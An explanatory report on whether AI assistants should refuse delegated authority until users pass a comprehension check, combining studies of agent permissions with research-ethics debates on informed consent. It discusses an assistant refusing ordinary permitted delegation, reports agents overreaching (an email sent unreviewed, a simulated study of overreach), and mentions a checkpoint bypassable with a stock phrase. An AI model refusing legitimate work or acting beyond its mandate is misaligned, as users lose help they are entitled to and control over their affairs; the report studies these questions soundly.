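# Should AI assistants refuse delegation until people pass a comprehension check?

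## Handing decisions to an AI assistant and the proposal to test first

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to respond to requests in ordinary language. Until recently most of them only gave answers, but many now also send email, fill in forms, buy things, edit files and run commands on a computer, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A person who lets an assistant do this gives it authority, often without a clear idea of how much. One proposed safeguard is modeled on research ethics, where researchers in some studies quiz volunteers before enrolling them. The assistant would decline the authority until the person had shown, by answering questions, that they understood it.

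*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Here the word is used slightly more broadly, to mean giving an assistant authority to decide or act without asking each time. The person who gives the authority is the principal. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge how much work an AI should do separately from who should make the consequential decisions. Someone might let an assistant fill in a whole tax return and still want to choose which deductions to claim.

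The principal gives the assistant a mandate, which has a scope (what the assistant may do), a duration, limits, and some way for the principal to withdraw it. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that under European law, an agent's act binds the principal only within the authority granted, except where the agent appears to have authority it wasn't given. A principal who doesn't know where the mandate ends therefore can't tell what they might owe.

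The rest of this report uses three invented people as examples. Ana is 79, has mild memory loss and reads poorly. She wants an assistant to handle her bills and official letters, but she might fail a written test of the arrangement that would help her most. Ben owns a small business and wants an agent to buy, sign and shortlist job applicants, so the authority he delegates would affect people who never agreed to it. Chloe understands everything about what her assistant may do and how to stop it, so she would pass any test, and she still wants to hand over nearly every decision she makes.

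### How people give permission now

The usual safeguard today is the confirmation prompt, where the agent stops, describes an action and waits for a click. The main alternative is a standing permission, which covers a whole class of actions in advance, much as a phone lets an app use the camera "always" or "never". Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser. Other products combined frequent prompts with automatic review by an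 AI model, and users could barely inspect or control that review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, who over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made automatic review the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company concedes that most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove on its own that people had stopped reading.

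However, removing the prompts makes nearly everything depend on one choice at the start, where the principal previously made hundreds of small choices and could catch a bad one. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls this background delegation and gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which can book restaurants, organise travel and buy tickets while the user does something else.

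How well do people understand what they are permitting? Two studies from 2026 come at this from different sides.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, who ought to understand agents better than most people, and then built a survey from the findings. The survey drew 115 usable responses, 107 of which covered the questions on permissions. In it, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. These are different samples, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence, but people may well find it easier to tick a box than to explain what they understand.

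The practitioners mainly understood what they could see (changed files, logs and outputs). They were much less sure how an agent decided what to do or when to ask. When an agent requested permission, 47.7% said they read the request carefully, 33.6% skimmed it and 20.6% approved it by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Still, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access, meaning full control of the machine.

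Writing rules for an agent in advance may not keep it from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving review to a model. Most of the overreaching actions got through because a human explicitly approved them.

The other study, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), is about what people feel after the agent has acted. Pochampally, An and Chen surveyed 64 students at Virginia Tech and picked 20 of them, all computer science undergraduates, for individual sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and run commands. Each student did five tasks with the agent: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days, and checking an assignment before submission.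 After each task, they rated the agent on seven five-point scales.

Trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for every other task. The wish for the agent to ask before acting was also strongest there, at 4.65, compared with at most 2.85 elsewhere. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that the person who delegated the task accepts that the agent did it competently but regrets that it went ahead without explicit authorisation. They suspect that the regret arises because the action can't be undone and is visible to other people, though they admit that the email task differed from the others in several ways at once.

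The task was to draft *and send* an email. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought "there should exist a guardrail" against taking such a final step unreviewed. So in at least one case the agent followed the literal instruction, but the student had a different idea of what it authorised. Asking the student beforehand, "Will you see the email before it goes?" could have exposed the mismatch. A preview could have done so without a quiz, and 15 of the 20 students asked for one.

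Both studies relied on what people reported about themselves and didn't check anyone's understanding against the facts. They sampled people with technical training, so nobody like Ana took part.

### Why obedience gives no protection

A well-behaved assistant may not remove the need for a comprehension check. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". His earlier essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what their employer wants. Because the definition concerns only motive, an aligned assistant can still be mistaken about what the principal wants, and what the principal wants may not be sensible.

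Suppose Chloe tells an intent-aligned assistant to run her life. The assistant tries to do what she wants, and she wants it to take over, so its alignment gives it no reason to refuse.

One reply is that a good assistant tries to work out what a person wants, beyond the literal instruction. This reply has some merit in Ana's case. If she agrees to an arrangement she has misunderstood, an assistant trying to do what she wants has every reason to find out what she thought she was agreeing to. The reply doesn't apply to Chloe, because she wants exactly what she asked for.

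The worry about Chloe grows when there are millions of people like her. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any sudden takeover. People influence these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to function. Each transfer weakens that influence a little, and those who hold back fall behind their competitors. This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues state outright that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent it.

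People may also like handing over control while it happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The study covers individual conversations, not a whole civilisation losing control, but it suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are being disempowered, so a company that tunes its assistant to please users would get little warning from their ratings. Whether informed choice would be a better safeguard is a separate question.

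### The proposal

The proposal is that an AI assistant should refuse a mandate until the person giving it has answered questions about it well enough to show that they understand it. The refusal makes the check compulsory, unlike three other measures. A notice only displays the terms. A confirmation click records that someone agreed, even if they read none of the terms. An optional quiz tests understanding, but the mandate takes effect whatever the score.

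*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) compared a quiz that people had to pass before consenting with one that they did not. The researchers asked 293 parents of young children to read the privacy policy of a learning website and answer six questions from memory. They randomly assigned the parents to six groups, which saw the policy in different formats. In three groups, parents could consent whatever they scored. In the other three, parents who scored below 80% reviewed the policy and retook the quiz, and those who failed again could not consent.

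Most parents failed at the first attempt, even in the best group, where 41.7% passed. In the groups with no barrier, 97.3% of those who failed consented anyway. That figure needs careful interpretation. Those parents had just seen the correct answers to the questions they got wrong, so some may have understood more when they consented than their scores indicate. They were also playing the part of a parent choosing a website, with little at stake.

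Anyone who designs a compulsory check must decide what the person has to understand, what score counts as a pass, and what happens to someone who fails.

The check's content comes first because the other two mean little without it. Ben's questions might cover whether the agent can sign a contract he hasn't seen and how he would stop it halfway through a purchase, but they shouldn't extend to how a language model works.

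Setting a pass mark can implicitly allow people to misunderstand something important. With six questions and an 80% pass mark, a parent needs five right answers, so they could pass while wrong about any one term, including the one that mattered most for their child. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a stricter check in programming. The tool blocks a code change until the developer correctly answers all three multiple-choice questions about it. However, it allows unlimited retries, so a patient guesser will eventually pass.

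Designers have the most choice over what happens when someone fails the check. They can send people back to the material, as both of these examples do, or shut them out for good. An assistant could also keep helping without accepting standing authority. It could go on reading Ana's letters aloud and drafting her replies, but ask her before sending each one or paying a bill. She would keep most of the assistance, but would face the constant interruptions she may have wanted to escape.

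### What anyone has built

Nobody appears to have built a compulsory check for the mandates people give to general AI assistants, or published a full proposal for one. Related checks and proposals do exist, and some are quite similar.

The closest example of a comprehension check inside an assistant is a design for health care. Jaggi, Carli and colleagues, in *Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems*, added a consent module to EREBOTS, a framework for building virtual assistants. The module splits the consent form into sections and asks the user questions about each one. Users who answer wrongly must review the section and try again. The module also repeats questions later, during ordinary use, to check whether the user still understands, which would matter a lot for someone with Ana's memory. However, the consent covers only the use of personal data, not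 the assistant's authority to act.

Programmers have gone further with comprehension checks than anyone else, perhaps because so many of them now ship code that an AI wrote. Besides the tool from IslandBytes, dkamm's *PR Quiz* uses AI to quiz the human reviewer on an agent's code and can block the code's release. Microsoft's *Comprehension Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that asks the developer, before any medium- or high-impact task, to say briefly what the change will do. If the developer replies with something like "ok" or "go", the agent asks for a more specific answer. But the developer can bypass the check by typing "reviewed, proceed", so anyone who knows the phrase can continue without showing that they understand the change. All three tools test whether someone understands a piece of work, but a person can understand every line of a program without knowing what else the agent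 has permission to access.

Other proposals would give users general tests or training. *The AI Driver's Licence* argues that users of advanced AI should need a licence, earned through minimal technical and ethical training. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for better education for people who delegate. Either proposal might make Ben a more careful principal, but it wouldn't show that he understood the particular mandate he was about to give. Similarly, a driving licence doesn't show that its holder knows what a new car's driver-assistance system can do, and some carmakers set a separate quiz on that.

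Work on authorisation mostly does not include checking that users understand what they sign. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in November 2026, comes closest to a written mandate. The user reviews and signs a record of permitted actions, prohibitions and a time window. The draft bars natural language from the fields that define the scope, so a user like Ana would depend on a plain-language summary of a record she could not read. Mateescu sets five conditions for legitimate delegation, including authorisation, bounded scope and oversight that users can follow, but does not require a test of the person delegating.

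*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the right question, whether an approval screen lets a non-expert understand what authority they are lending, but puts it to whoever reviews the system, so the person at the screen never has to answer anything. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, allows an agent four responses: act, ask for permission, request missing information, or refuse something harmful or inappropriate. None of them is meant for a person who has given permission but misunderstood it. Legislators have so far focused on giving users control over permissions. A discussion draft from US Senator Mark Warner, which CyberScoop reported in June 2026, would require providers to build in controls that let users clearly grant or revoke an agent's permission to act for them.

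## Whether consent is valid without understanding

The quiz before consent comes from medical research, where people defend it by claiming that valid consent requires understanding. Valid consent permits what would otherwise wrong the person, and it makes the difference between surgery and assault, or between a loan and a theft. If it requires understanding the terms, an assistant that relies on a mandate the person misunderstood is acting without permission. But if people can validly agree to things they have partly misunderstood, a compulsory check needs some other defence, such as the harm it prevents.

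### The standard view

In *Informed Consent* (2021), the philosophers Millum and Bromwich describe a "standard view" that many research ethicists at least profess. On this view, a researcher must disclose certain facts to a volunteer because the volunteer's consent is valid only if they understand all of those facts.

Millum and Bromwich find the view in four documents. One is the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. It requires volunteers to have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of the experiment and lists what they must learn beforehand: its nature, duration, purpose and methods, the hazards researchers can reasonably expect, and the possible effects on health.

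The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* has been a code for physicians who do research since it was adopted in 1964. Under the 2013 version, physicians are to seek consent only "after ensuring that the potential subject has understood the information". The current version, from 2024, also calls for appropriate access to research for underrepresented groups. A quiz could work against that aim if it screened out people who read poorly.

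The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) worded the requirement in two ways in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016). Guideline 9 requires researchers to confirm that a volunteer has "adequate understanding of the material facts". The commentary beneath it calls for adequate understanding of "the information provided". This covers much more, because CIOMS lists 26 items that volunteers should receive, including the sources of funding, and another nine for particular kinds of study. Only the commentary matches the standard view exactly. A researcher who followed the guideline alone could decide that the sponsor's name wasn't a material fact and not check whether the volunteer understood it.

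*The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission and published by the Department of Health and Human Services, goes furthest into how researchers should deal with comprehension. It makes investigators "responsible for ascertaining that the subject has comprehended the information" and adds that this duty grows as the risks become more serious. It gives testing a modest role, saying that an oral or written test may be suitable "on occasion", and doesn't say what should happen to someone who fails. Its main remedy for weak comprehension is to adapt the explanation to the person. Even people with severely limited comprehension should choose for themselves as far as they can, with a third party's permission as extra protection. Under these rules, someone like Ana would get a better explanation, and perhaps need a relative's permission, before anyone considered turning her away.

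None of the four documents requires perfect understanding, at least on a charitable reading. Millum and Bromwich suggest that an "adequate" understanding of risks might mean knowing roughly how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

The consent quiz is a little older than *The Belmont Report*. Miller and Willner suggested a "two-part consent form" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. One part described the study and the other asked the volunteer questions about it. The quiz that Ma and colleagues gave to parents follows the same pattern but adds a pass mark.

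### From the standard view to a compulsory test

The case for making such a test compulsory is short:

1. Consent is valid only if the person understands what the other side must disclose.
2. Many people who agree to take part in research lack that understanding.
3. A test can detect who lacks it.
4. Researchers shouldn't go ahead with someone whose consent they know to be invalid.
5. So researchers should test volunteers and not enrol those who fail.

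A lot of evidence supports premise 2. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey in which Joffe and colleagues questioned American cancer patients about the trials they were in. Of these patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Because the patients had already enrolled, some may have understood these points when they signed and forgotten them since. Still, the errors fit a well-known pattern called the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for personal care. They assume that a doctor has chosen each procedure for their benefit, when the researchers are following a fixed protocol designed to answer a scientific question.

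Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and someone can pass a test without understanding (a false pass) or fail it despite understanding (a false fail).

Premise 4 depends on what the researcher knows. Millum and Bromwich accept that a doctor with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may be innocently mistaken about having consent, and may then be ethically permitted to go ahead. A researcher can't claim that excuse after a participant fails a test, so one who wants to fill a trial has a reason not to test at all. This is perhaps an underrated argument for making the test compulsory.

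Millum and Bromwich think the standard view implies that many research volunteers have given invalid consent, and they count this against the view. If researchers believed that so much consent was invalid, there should have been an outcry, and trials should have stopped until researchers could test volunteers for understanding and exclude those who lacked it. Instead, research has continued much as before, and one expert panel became less sure of its own list of essential facts after seeing how many people failed to understand them all.

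The muted reaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may show that researchers don't believe the standard view or only that stopping trials is expensive. Gutmann Koch (2024) also objects to the status quo and wants the law to add comprehension to the doctor's duty of disclosure, partly to reduce inequalities in the consent process. So the argument against premise 1 can't rest on what the profession tolerates.

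### An aspiration or a minimum

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues against premise 1 in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007; first published in *The Lancet* in 2003). He argues that the standard view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum ethical standard. Researchers should explain a study in the hope that volunteers will understand all of it, but it doesn't follow that consent is invalid whenever they don't. In his view, researchers have separate duties to disclose information and to obtain voluntary agreement, and people have wrongly merged the two into a single duty to produce understanding. He also objects that the standard view makes investigators wholly responsible for comprehension, and that enforcing it would end many studies that are otherwise ethical.

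Sreenivasan's main example is a trial that is good for the participant, even without counting any benefits the research may have for other people. An ethics committee has approved it, and it is past Phase I, the early stage of human drug testing. A competent adult hears the relevant facts and volunteers but misjudges the balance of risks and benefits. He calls this person's consent "perfectly valid". People were supposed to understand the risks so that they could protect their own interests, and here independent reviewers have already done that for them.

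Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials are no riskier than ordinary care. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments, neither known to be worse, will usually require additional blood draws, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures to collect data, and these add risk without helping the participant. A few studies need only the results of ordinary treatment, but Bromwich says participants in those studies are right to believe that their care is directed at their wellbeing, so they have no therapeutic misconception to excuse. Sreenivasan also can't extend his argument to all low-risk research, because his reason for overlooking the misunderstanding is that the participant's interests are fully protected, and they no longer are if a trial is even slightly riskier than standard care.

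Part of this reply seems hasty. A patient in one of those harmless studies might still believe that the doctor picked the drug for them personally, when a computer picked it at random. That patient would have misunderstood the study, even if the mistake did them no harm.

Bromwich has a better answer to another of Sreenivasan's arguments, the suggestion that if we respect a person's ignorant refusal to join a trial, we should also respect an ignorant agreement, at least where the trial is good for them. Bromwich points out that people have a right to control their own bodies and property. Someone who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but leaving her alone doesn't violate her rights, whereas carrying out a procedure she accepted out of ignorance intrudes on her without proper permission. The same reasoning explains why a compulsory check would question only people who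 accept a mandate. If Ana turns down an assistant because she has misunderstood it, she loses some help, but if she accepts one for the same reason, it reads her letters and spends her money without her proper permission.

Bromwich still accepts Sreenivasan's distinction between an aspiration and a minimum, but she rejects the idea that the minimum could be close to zero. She argues that consent can't be "substantially ignorant", because then it is unclear what the person has permitted, and a researcher who knows about the ignorance can hardly believe they have permission. She objects only to comprehension tests that cover everything, and she hopes that working out the minimum would help researchers write better ones.

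### Consent as a fair transaction

One can also reject premise 1 by arguing that how much understanding consent requires depends on what is at stake, as Miller and Wertheimer do in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011). They propose that consent is valid when researchers treat people fairly in making decisions that fit their own preferences and values. They reject the view that valid consent is an "autonomous authorization", an act of choosing that requires substantial understanding.

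Miller and Wertheimer's argument relies largely on two cases, which the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R describes in a tribute to Wertheimer. In the first, researchers randomly assign people with depression to one of two standard treatments with similar expected risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some participants still believe that a doctor will choose the treatment that suits them best. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to treat these people's voluntary agreement as invalid, and unfair to exclude them from a trial that may help them and probably won't harm them. In the second case, the trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. A participant with the same false belief doesn't realise they may get no active treatment, and Miller and Wertheimer judge their consent invalid.

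The participants in both trials make the same mistake, so the difference in validity must come from the consequences. Miller and Wertheimer think researchers should work harder to promote and test comprehension as the possible disadvantages grow. They consider rigorous testing an unreasonable burden in low-risk studies, but say researchers must still explain the study in plain language and should generally enrol people only when reasonably confident that they understand enough.

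Miller and Wertheimer also complain that the autonomous-authorization model doesn't give researchers fair notice of when consent counts as valid. This complaint could favour a quiz, because researchers can't easily tell when someone has reached "substantial understanding", whereas a published pass mark would give them a clear standard. But the standard would still be a bad one if the quiz asked the wrong questions.

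In its tribute, PRIM&R doubts that risk should decide how much understanding matters. It argues that people who join research ought to know that they are research subjects, because research aims at general knowledge rather than their personal benefit, however safe the study is. On this view, some facts matter because people need them to understand what kind of relationship they are entering, even when not knowing them would do no harm.

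Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, raises a related problem. A volunteer is willing to join a trial and has had a fair opportunity to learn about it, but doesn't want to know. If a researcher who knows the volunteer is uninformed shouldn't enrol her, the autonomous-authorization view explains why, whereas a view that requires only a fair opportunity has trouble explaining it. Miller and Wertheimer could say that enrolling her is acceptable in a trivial study but wrong in a dangerous one. But then the danger would explain why it is wrong, and the fair opportunity would not be part of the explanation.

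Jansen argues that clinical care and clinical research need different models of consent. In ordinary care, disclosure could be a matter of fairness, which means giving patients access to the facts whether or not they attend to them. Research is different because researchers have aims besides the participants' good and could exploit participants in pursuing those aims. An AI company that earns more when people delegate more may, in this respect, resemble the researcher more than the family doctor.

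### The same understanding in two drug trials

Millum and Bromwich give the most detailed argument against premise 1. They first ask why understanding should matter for consent, and find two answers in the literature.

On the interests view, people must understand every fact about the research that affects their interests. Millum and Bromwich read the bioethicists David Wendler and Christine Grady as holding this view. It is demanding, but it doesn't require people to understand every disclosed fact. Wendler has published a paper on whether participants must understand randomisation, and the interests view suggests that they must if random assignment affects their interests. On the inducements view, a version of which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defend, people must understand whatever they would consider relevant to the decision. The two views differ when someone doesn't care about a fact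 that affects their interests, or cares a great deal about one that doesn't.

Millum and Bromwich then imagine two trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. Both trials are run impeccably except for what the researcher discloses about the risks.

In the honest trial, the researcher knows only about risks A and B. Nobody knows about risks C or D, so she isn't negligent. She tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks, and he understands and agrees. In the concealing trial, the researcher also knows about C, but she tells the volunteer exactly what the honest researcher said. He too understands and agrees.

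Consent seems clearly valid in the honest trial and clearly invalid in the concealing one. Yet both volunteers understand the same things, and neither is better placed to protect his interests or follow his values. Their understanding therefore can't explain why only one of them gives valid consent.

A defender of the standard view could amend it to require that the volunteer understand whatever the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. This gives the right verdict in both trials, but Millum and Bromwich ask what could justify it. If understanding matters because it protects the volunteer's interests, there is no reason to limit that protection to the facts one researcher happens to know. Another amendment would require the volunteer to understand whatever he could know. But suppose an acquaintance of the volunteer in the honest trial has just read an unpublished study that reveals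 risk C. The volunteer could now learn about C by talking to this acquaintance, but it would be absurd if his consent became invalid because they hadn't talked.

Their own explanation separates the two requirements. Disclosure is meant to prevent a kind of illegitimate control. A researcher who conceals a fact decides what the volunteer gets to weigh, and so takes over part of his decision, even if she only wants to spare him worry. She must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear it. She can also exercise control by disclosing facts badly, for example with a misleading form that calls headaches after a lumbar puncture rare and brief when up to a third of patients get one, or with an accurate explanation in a language the volunteer doesn't speak.

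Understanding has a different basis. A person has to understand enough to be consenting at all. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient mishears a question about traffic, his "yes" isn't consent to the needle. From this, Millum and Bromwich derive three things that a person must understand:

- that someone is asking for their consent;
- how to give or refuse it;
- what they are consenting to.

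Understanding what one is consenting to means understanding how consent changes who may do what. Much of this can go unspoken. A patient who agrees to let a nurse "draw blood" knows that this means a small amount from the arm, so the agreement wouldn't permit the nurse to take two pints. A person may also have to understand something that nobody needs to disclose, such as that signing the form counts as agreeing.

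Millum and Bromwich argue that people can give valid consent without understanding the risks or purpose of what they agree to. For example, people can lend a car for an hour without asking what it is for, and volunteers can validly agree to take a drug whose risks nobody knows yet. Millum and Bromwich therefore conclude that many of the cancer patients who misunderstood their trials may have given valid consent, provided that the researchers gave them a fair opportunity to understand the risks and purpose.

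### What the two trials leave open

A compulsory check would stop a volunteer who hears about A, B and C from a scrupulous researcher, takes in only A and B, and signs. Neither trial includes such a volunteer. On Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent is valid. The two trials don't establish this by themselves, because one could think that disclosure prevents illegitimate control and that understanding the disclosed risks also matters, for a different reason.

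Millum and Bromwich would answer with the case of the drug whose risks nobody knows. However, the volunteer in the honest trial has been warned of unknown risks and believes nothing false, while the volunteer who missed C is mistaken about what he is agreeing to. Much of the disagreement about compulsory tests is over whether a false belief about risk invalidates consent when knowingly accepting unknown risks doesn't.

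Beauchamp maintains that the basic meaning of informed consent is autonomous authorization. In Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, he criticises a different proposal, which defines consent by its functions, for not including respect for autonomy among them. Someone who shares his view could say that the volunteer who missed C authorised the drug but didn't do so autonomously, so his consent might not be valid. Millum and Bromwich would presumably reply that the volunteer did use his right to decide, even if he used it badly.

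The phrase "what they are consenting to" is also somewhat ambiguous, because the same act can be accurately described in many ways, and some descriptions include facts that others leave out. A participant in a randomised trial permits a doctor to give them a pill, but they also permit the doctor to let chance decide which pill. If the second description is the right one, participants have to understand randomisation after all, and PRIM&R's point about knowing that one is a research subject also applies. Millum and Bromwich's rule that people must grasp how the permissions change may therefore require more understanding than their short list suggests.

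Millum and Bromwich accept that it can be wrong to enrol someone whose consent is valid. In their example, Billy has epilepsy that drugs don't control and is considering an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains everything, and he barely skims the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, which may be enough for valid consent, but he probably hasn't grasped how dangerous it is. They think it would be wrong to enrol him like this, because the consent process should also help people make good decisions by their own standards, and researchers have a professional duty of care to provide that help. This duty is weaker than the duty to obtain valid consent, but it becomes much stricter when the participant has a lot to lose. They conclude that researchers should sometimes test whether people understand enough to waive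 their rights and enough to decide well.

Test results can also show that the explanation was at fault. Millum and Bromwich argue that because researchers now know a good deal about which explanations fail, continuing to use those explanations when better ones are available risks the same illegitimate control as hiding a fact. Consent forms are probably among the explanations that fail, because they look like the terms and conditions that most people accept without reading.

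### What the law asks of doctors

Courts consider a narrower question than philosophers do, which is whether a doctor should be liable when a patient didn't understand. *Informed Consent in Practice* (2010) found the English law of disclosure uncertain and noted how hard it is for doctors to judge how much a patient must understand for consent to be valid. The UK Supreme Court clarified part of this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). As Leung (2024) explains, doctors must take "reasonable care to ensure" that patients are aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. They don't have to guarantee that patients know these things.

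A later English case shows what such care can involve. *Mordel v Royal Berkshire and the objective of informed consent*, an analysis by the law firm Weightmans, describes a 2019 negligence claim by a patient who had declined a screening test in pregnancy. The claim succeeded even though she had received the information she needed. The judge held that the sonographer should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether her refusal was informed. These were to check that the patient had discussed the screening with a midwife and had the official leaflet, and to ask her a few brief questions to make sure she understood what the screening involved and what it was for.

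The patient in this case had refused, and on Bromwich's account a refusal violates none of the patient's rights, even when she doesn't understand what she is refusing. But she sued for negligence, the breach of a duty of care, and a duty to help people decide well can apply to refusals as much as to agreements. The ruling is therefore compatible with Bromwich's asymmetry. It also suggests that a careful professional would check the understanding of people who refuse as well as those who accept.

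A Restatement, one of the American Law Institute's influential summaries of US common law, takes a similar position on informed consent (Hall 2024). A provider's liability depends on whether they made reasonable efforts to convey an adequate understanding, including by accommodating the particular patient's situation, and not on what the patient actually understood. Hall calls actual understanding an "admirable aspiration" but an impractical standard for minimally acceptable behaviour. This is close to Sreenivasan's distinction, though Sreenivasan's reason is moral rather than practical. The practical reason may have less force for software, which can put questions to millions of people at little cost to its maker but still couldn't make all of them understand.

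### What each position would have a check do

On the standard view, a compulsory check has to cover everything that must be disclosed, and a person who doesn't adequately understand one of the items can't go ahead, however small the stakes. This makes the check long and gives companies a bad incentive, since they could shorten it by arguing that they have less to disclose. The interests view attributed to Wendler would limit the check to facts that affect the particular person, so Ben and Ana would need different questions.

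Sreenivasan's position supports offering a quiz and explaining again to those who do badly, but not turning them away when a reliable independent judge has found the arrangement good for them. If Bromwich is right, few medical trials meet that condition, and someone would have to show that delegation to an AI assistant does. Miller and Wertheimer would make a check strict only where a misunderstanding could seriously harm the person. They could object that a strict check for a trivial permission treats people unfairly.

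Millum and Bromwich's account implies a two-part check. The a short compulsory part would test whether the person knows that they are giving permission, how to give or refuse it, and what it permits. They would have to get all three right, because each is necessary for consent. Questions about risk would be separate, and a wrong answer would prevent delegation only if the stakes were high enough for the duty of care to require it. A single pass mark across all the questions, like the one Ma and colleagues used, wouldn't fit this account.

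The legal cases support an even milder approach, in which whoever seeks the decision asks a few questions and corrects any misunderstandings.

All of these positions allow for a minimum that people must understand for their consent to be valid. Even Sreenivasan grants that consent "cannot be entirely ignorant", and on any of these views, someone who doesn't know what they are permitting hasn't permitted it. In medicine that minimum is often small. A nurse can explain a blood test in a sentence, but a mandate to act for someone over months, in situations neither side has foreseen, takes more explaining.

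## What a person who delegates would have to understand

People mostly delegate a job because they don't understand it or don't have time for it. Someone who knew enough tax law to pass an exam could probably fill in their own tax return, and someone with a free weekend to study for the exam could spend it on the return instead. A comprehension check on the subject would therefore exclude the people with the best reasons to delegate and admit those who could do the job themselves. A check worth having would need to test something other than knowledge of the subject.

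### Delegation as a way to avoid deciding

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) explains why it can be reasonable to hand over a decision. First-order decisions are ordinary ones, such as which expenses to deduct. A second-order decision is the choice of a strategy for avoiding first-order decisions or making them easier, such as adopting a rule, flipping a coin, taking a small, reversible step, or delegating.

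On this account, rational people try to limit the combined total of the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. The burden includes time, money, anxiety and boredom. People tend to delegate when deciding is a heavy burden and someone else is likely to make fewer or smaller mistakes. Some people, possibly including Chloe, also delegate decisions they would get right, because they don't want the responsibility.

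Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also sort the strategies by when the thinking happens. Rules take a lot of thought in advance and little afterwards, while delegation takes little in advance and leaves a lot for the delegate (whoever receives the authority) to do later. They prefer to avoid heavy thinking at both stages, and give Hamlet and dysfunctional governments as examples of it. A quiz on tax law would require heavy thinking at both stages, because Ana would have to study the subject before the assistant worked through it again.

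Delegating to a person burdens them, and they may charge for the work or refuse it. Most of these deterrents disappear with an AI assistant, so it becomes reasonable to delegate many decisions that nobody would have paid an accountant or a secretary to make.

Even so, a person who delegates has to judge whether the delegate will do well enough and how much to hand over, from asking for advice to giving up the decision entirely. Neither judgement requires much knowledge of tax.

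### The subject, the mandate and the delegate

Suppose Ana wants an assistant to do her taxes. She would have to understand the subject (tax law), the mandate, and the delegate (the assistant). The mandate covers whether the assistant may send the return without showing her, whether it may pay the bill, and how many years it may act for her. Understanding the assistant means knowing how it goes wrong and whose interests it serves.

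A person who delegates has to understand the mandate, because that is what she is permitting. This follows from Millum and Bromwich's requirement that people know what they are consenting to, and even Sreenivasan would presumably accept it. A mandate can be very simple. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts a thermostat's temperature setting as a minimal mandate, and people can set a thermostat without knowing any thermodynamics.

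People who use agents also seem to care more about what the agent is allowed to do than about the subject of the task. The students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues, for example, objected more to the missing preview than to the email itself. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Someone can know that they asked for a tax return without knowing that the assistant is also allowed to empty their inbox.

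Ana can give the assistant permission to do her taxes without being able to supervise it. If she knows nothing about tax, she can't notice its mistakes. That is a reason for somebody competent to supervise, but it doesn't have to be Ana. She does need a few basic facts to picture what the assistant might do. She should know that a return goes to the tax authority in her name and that a wrong one could cost her money.

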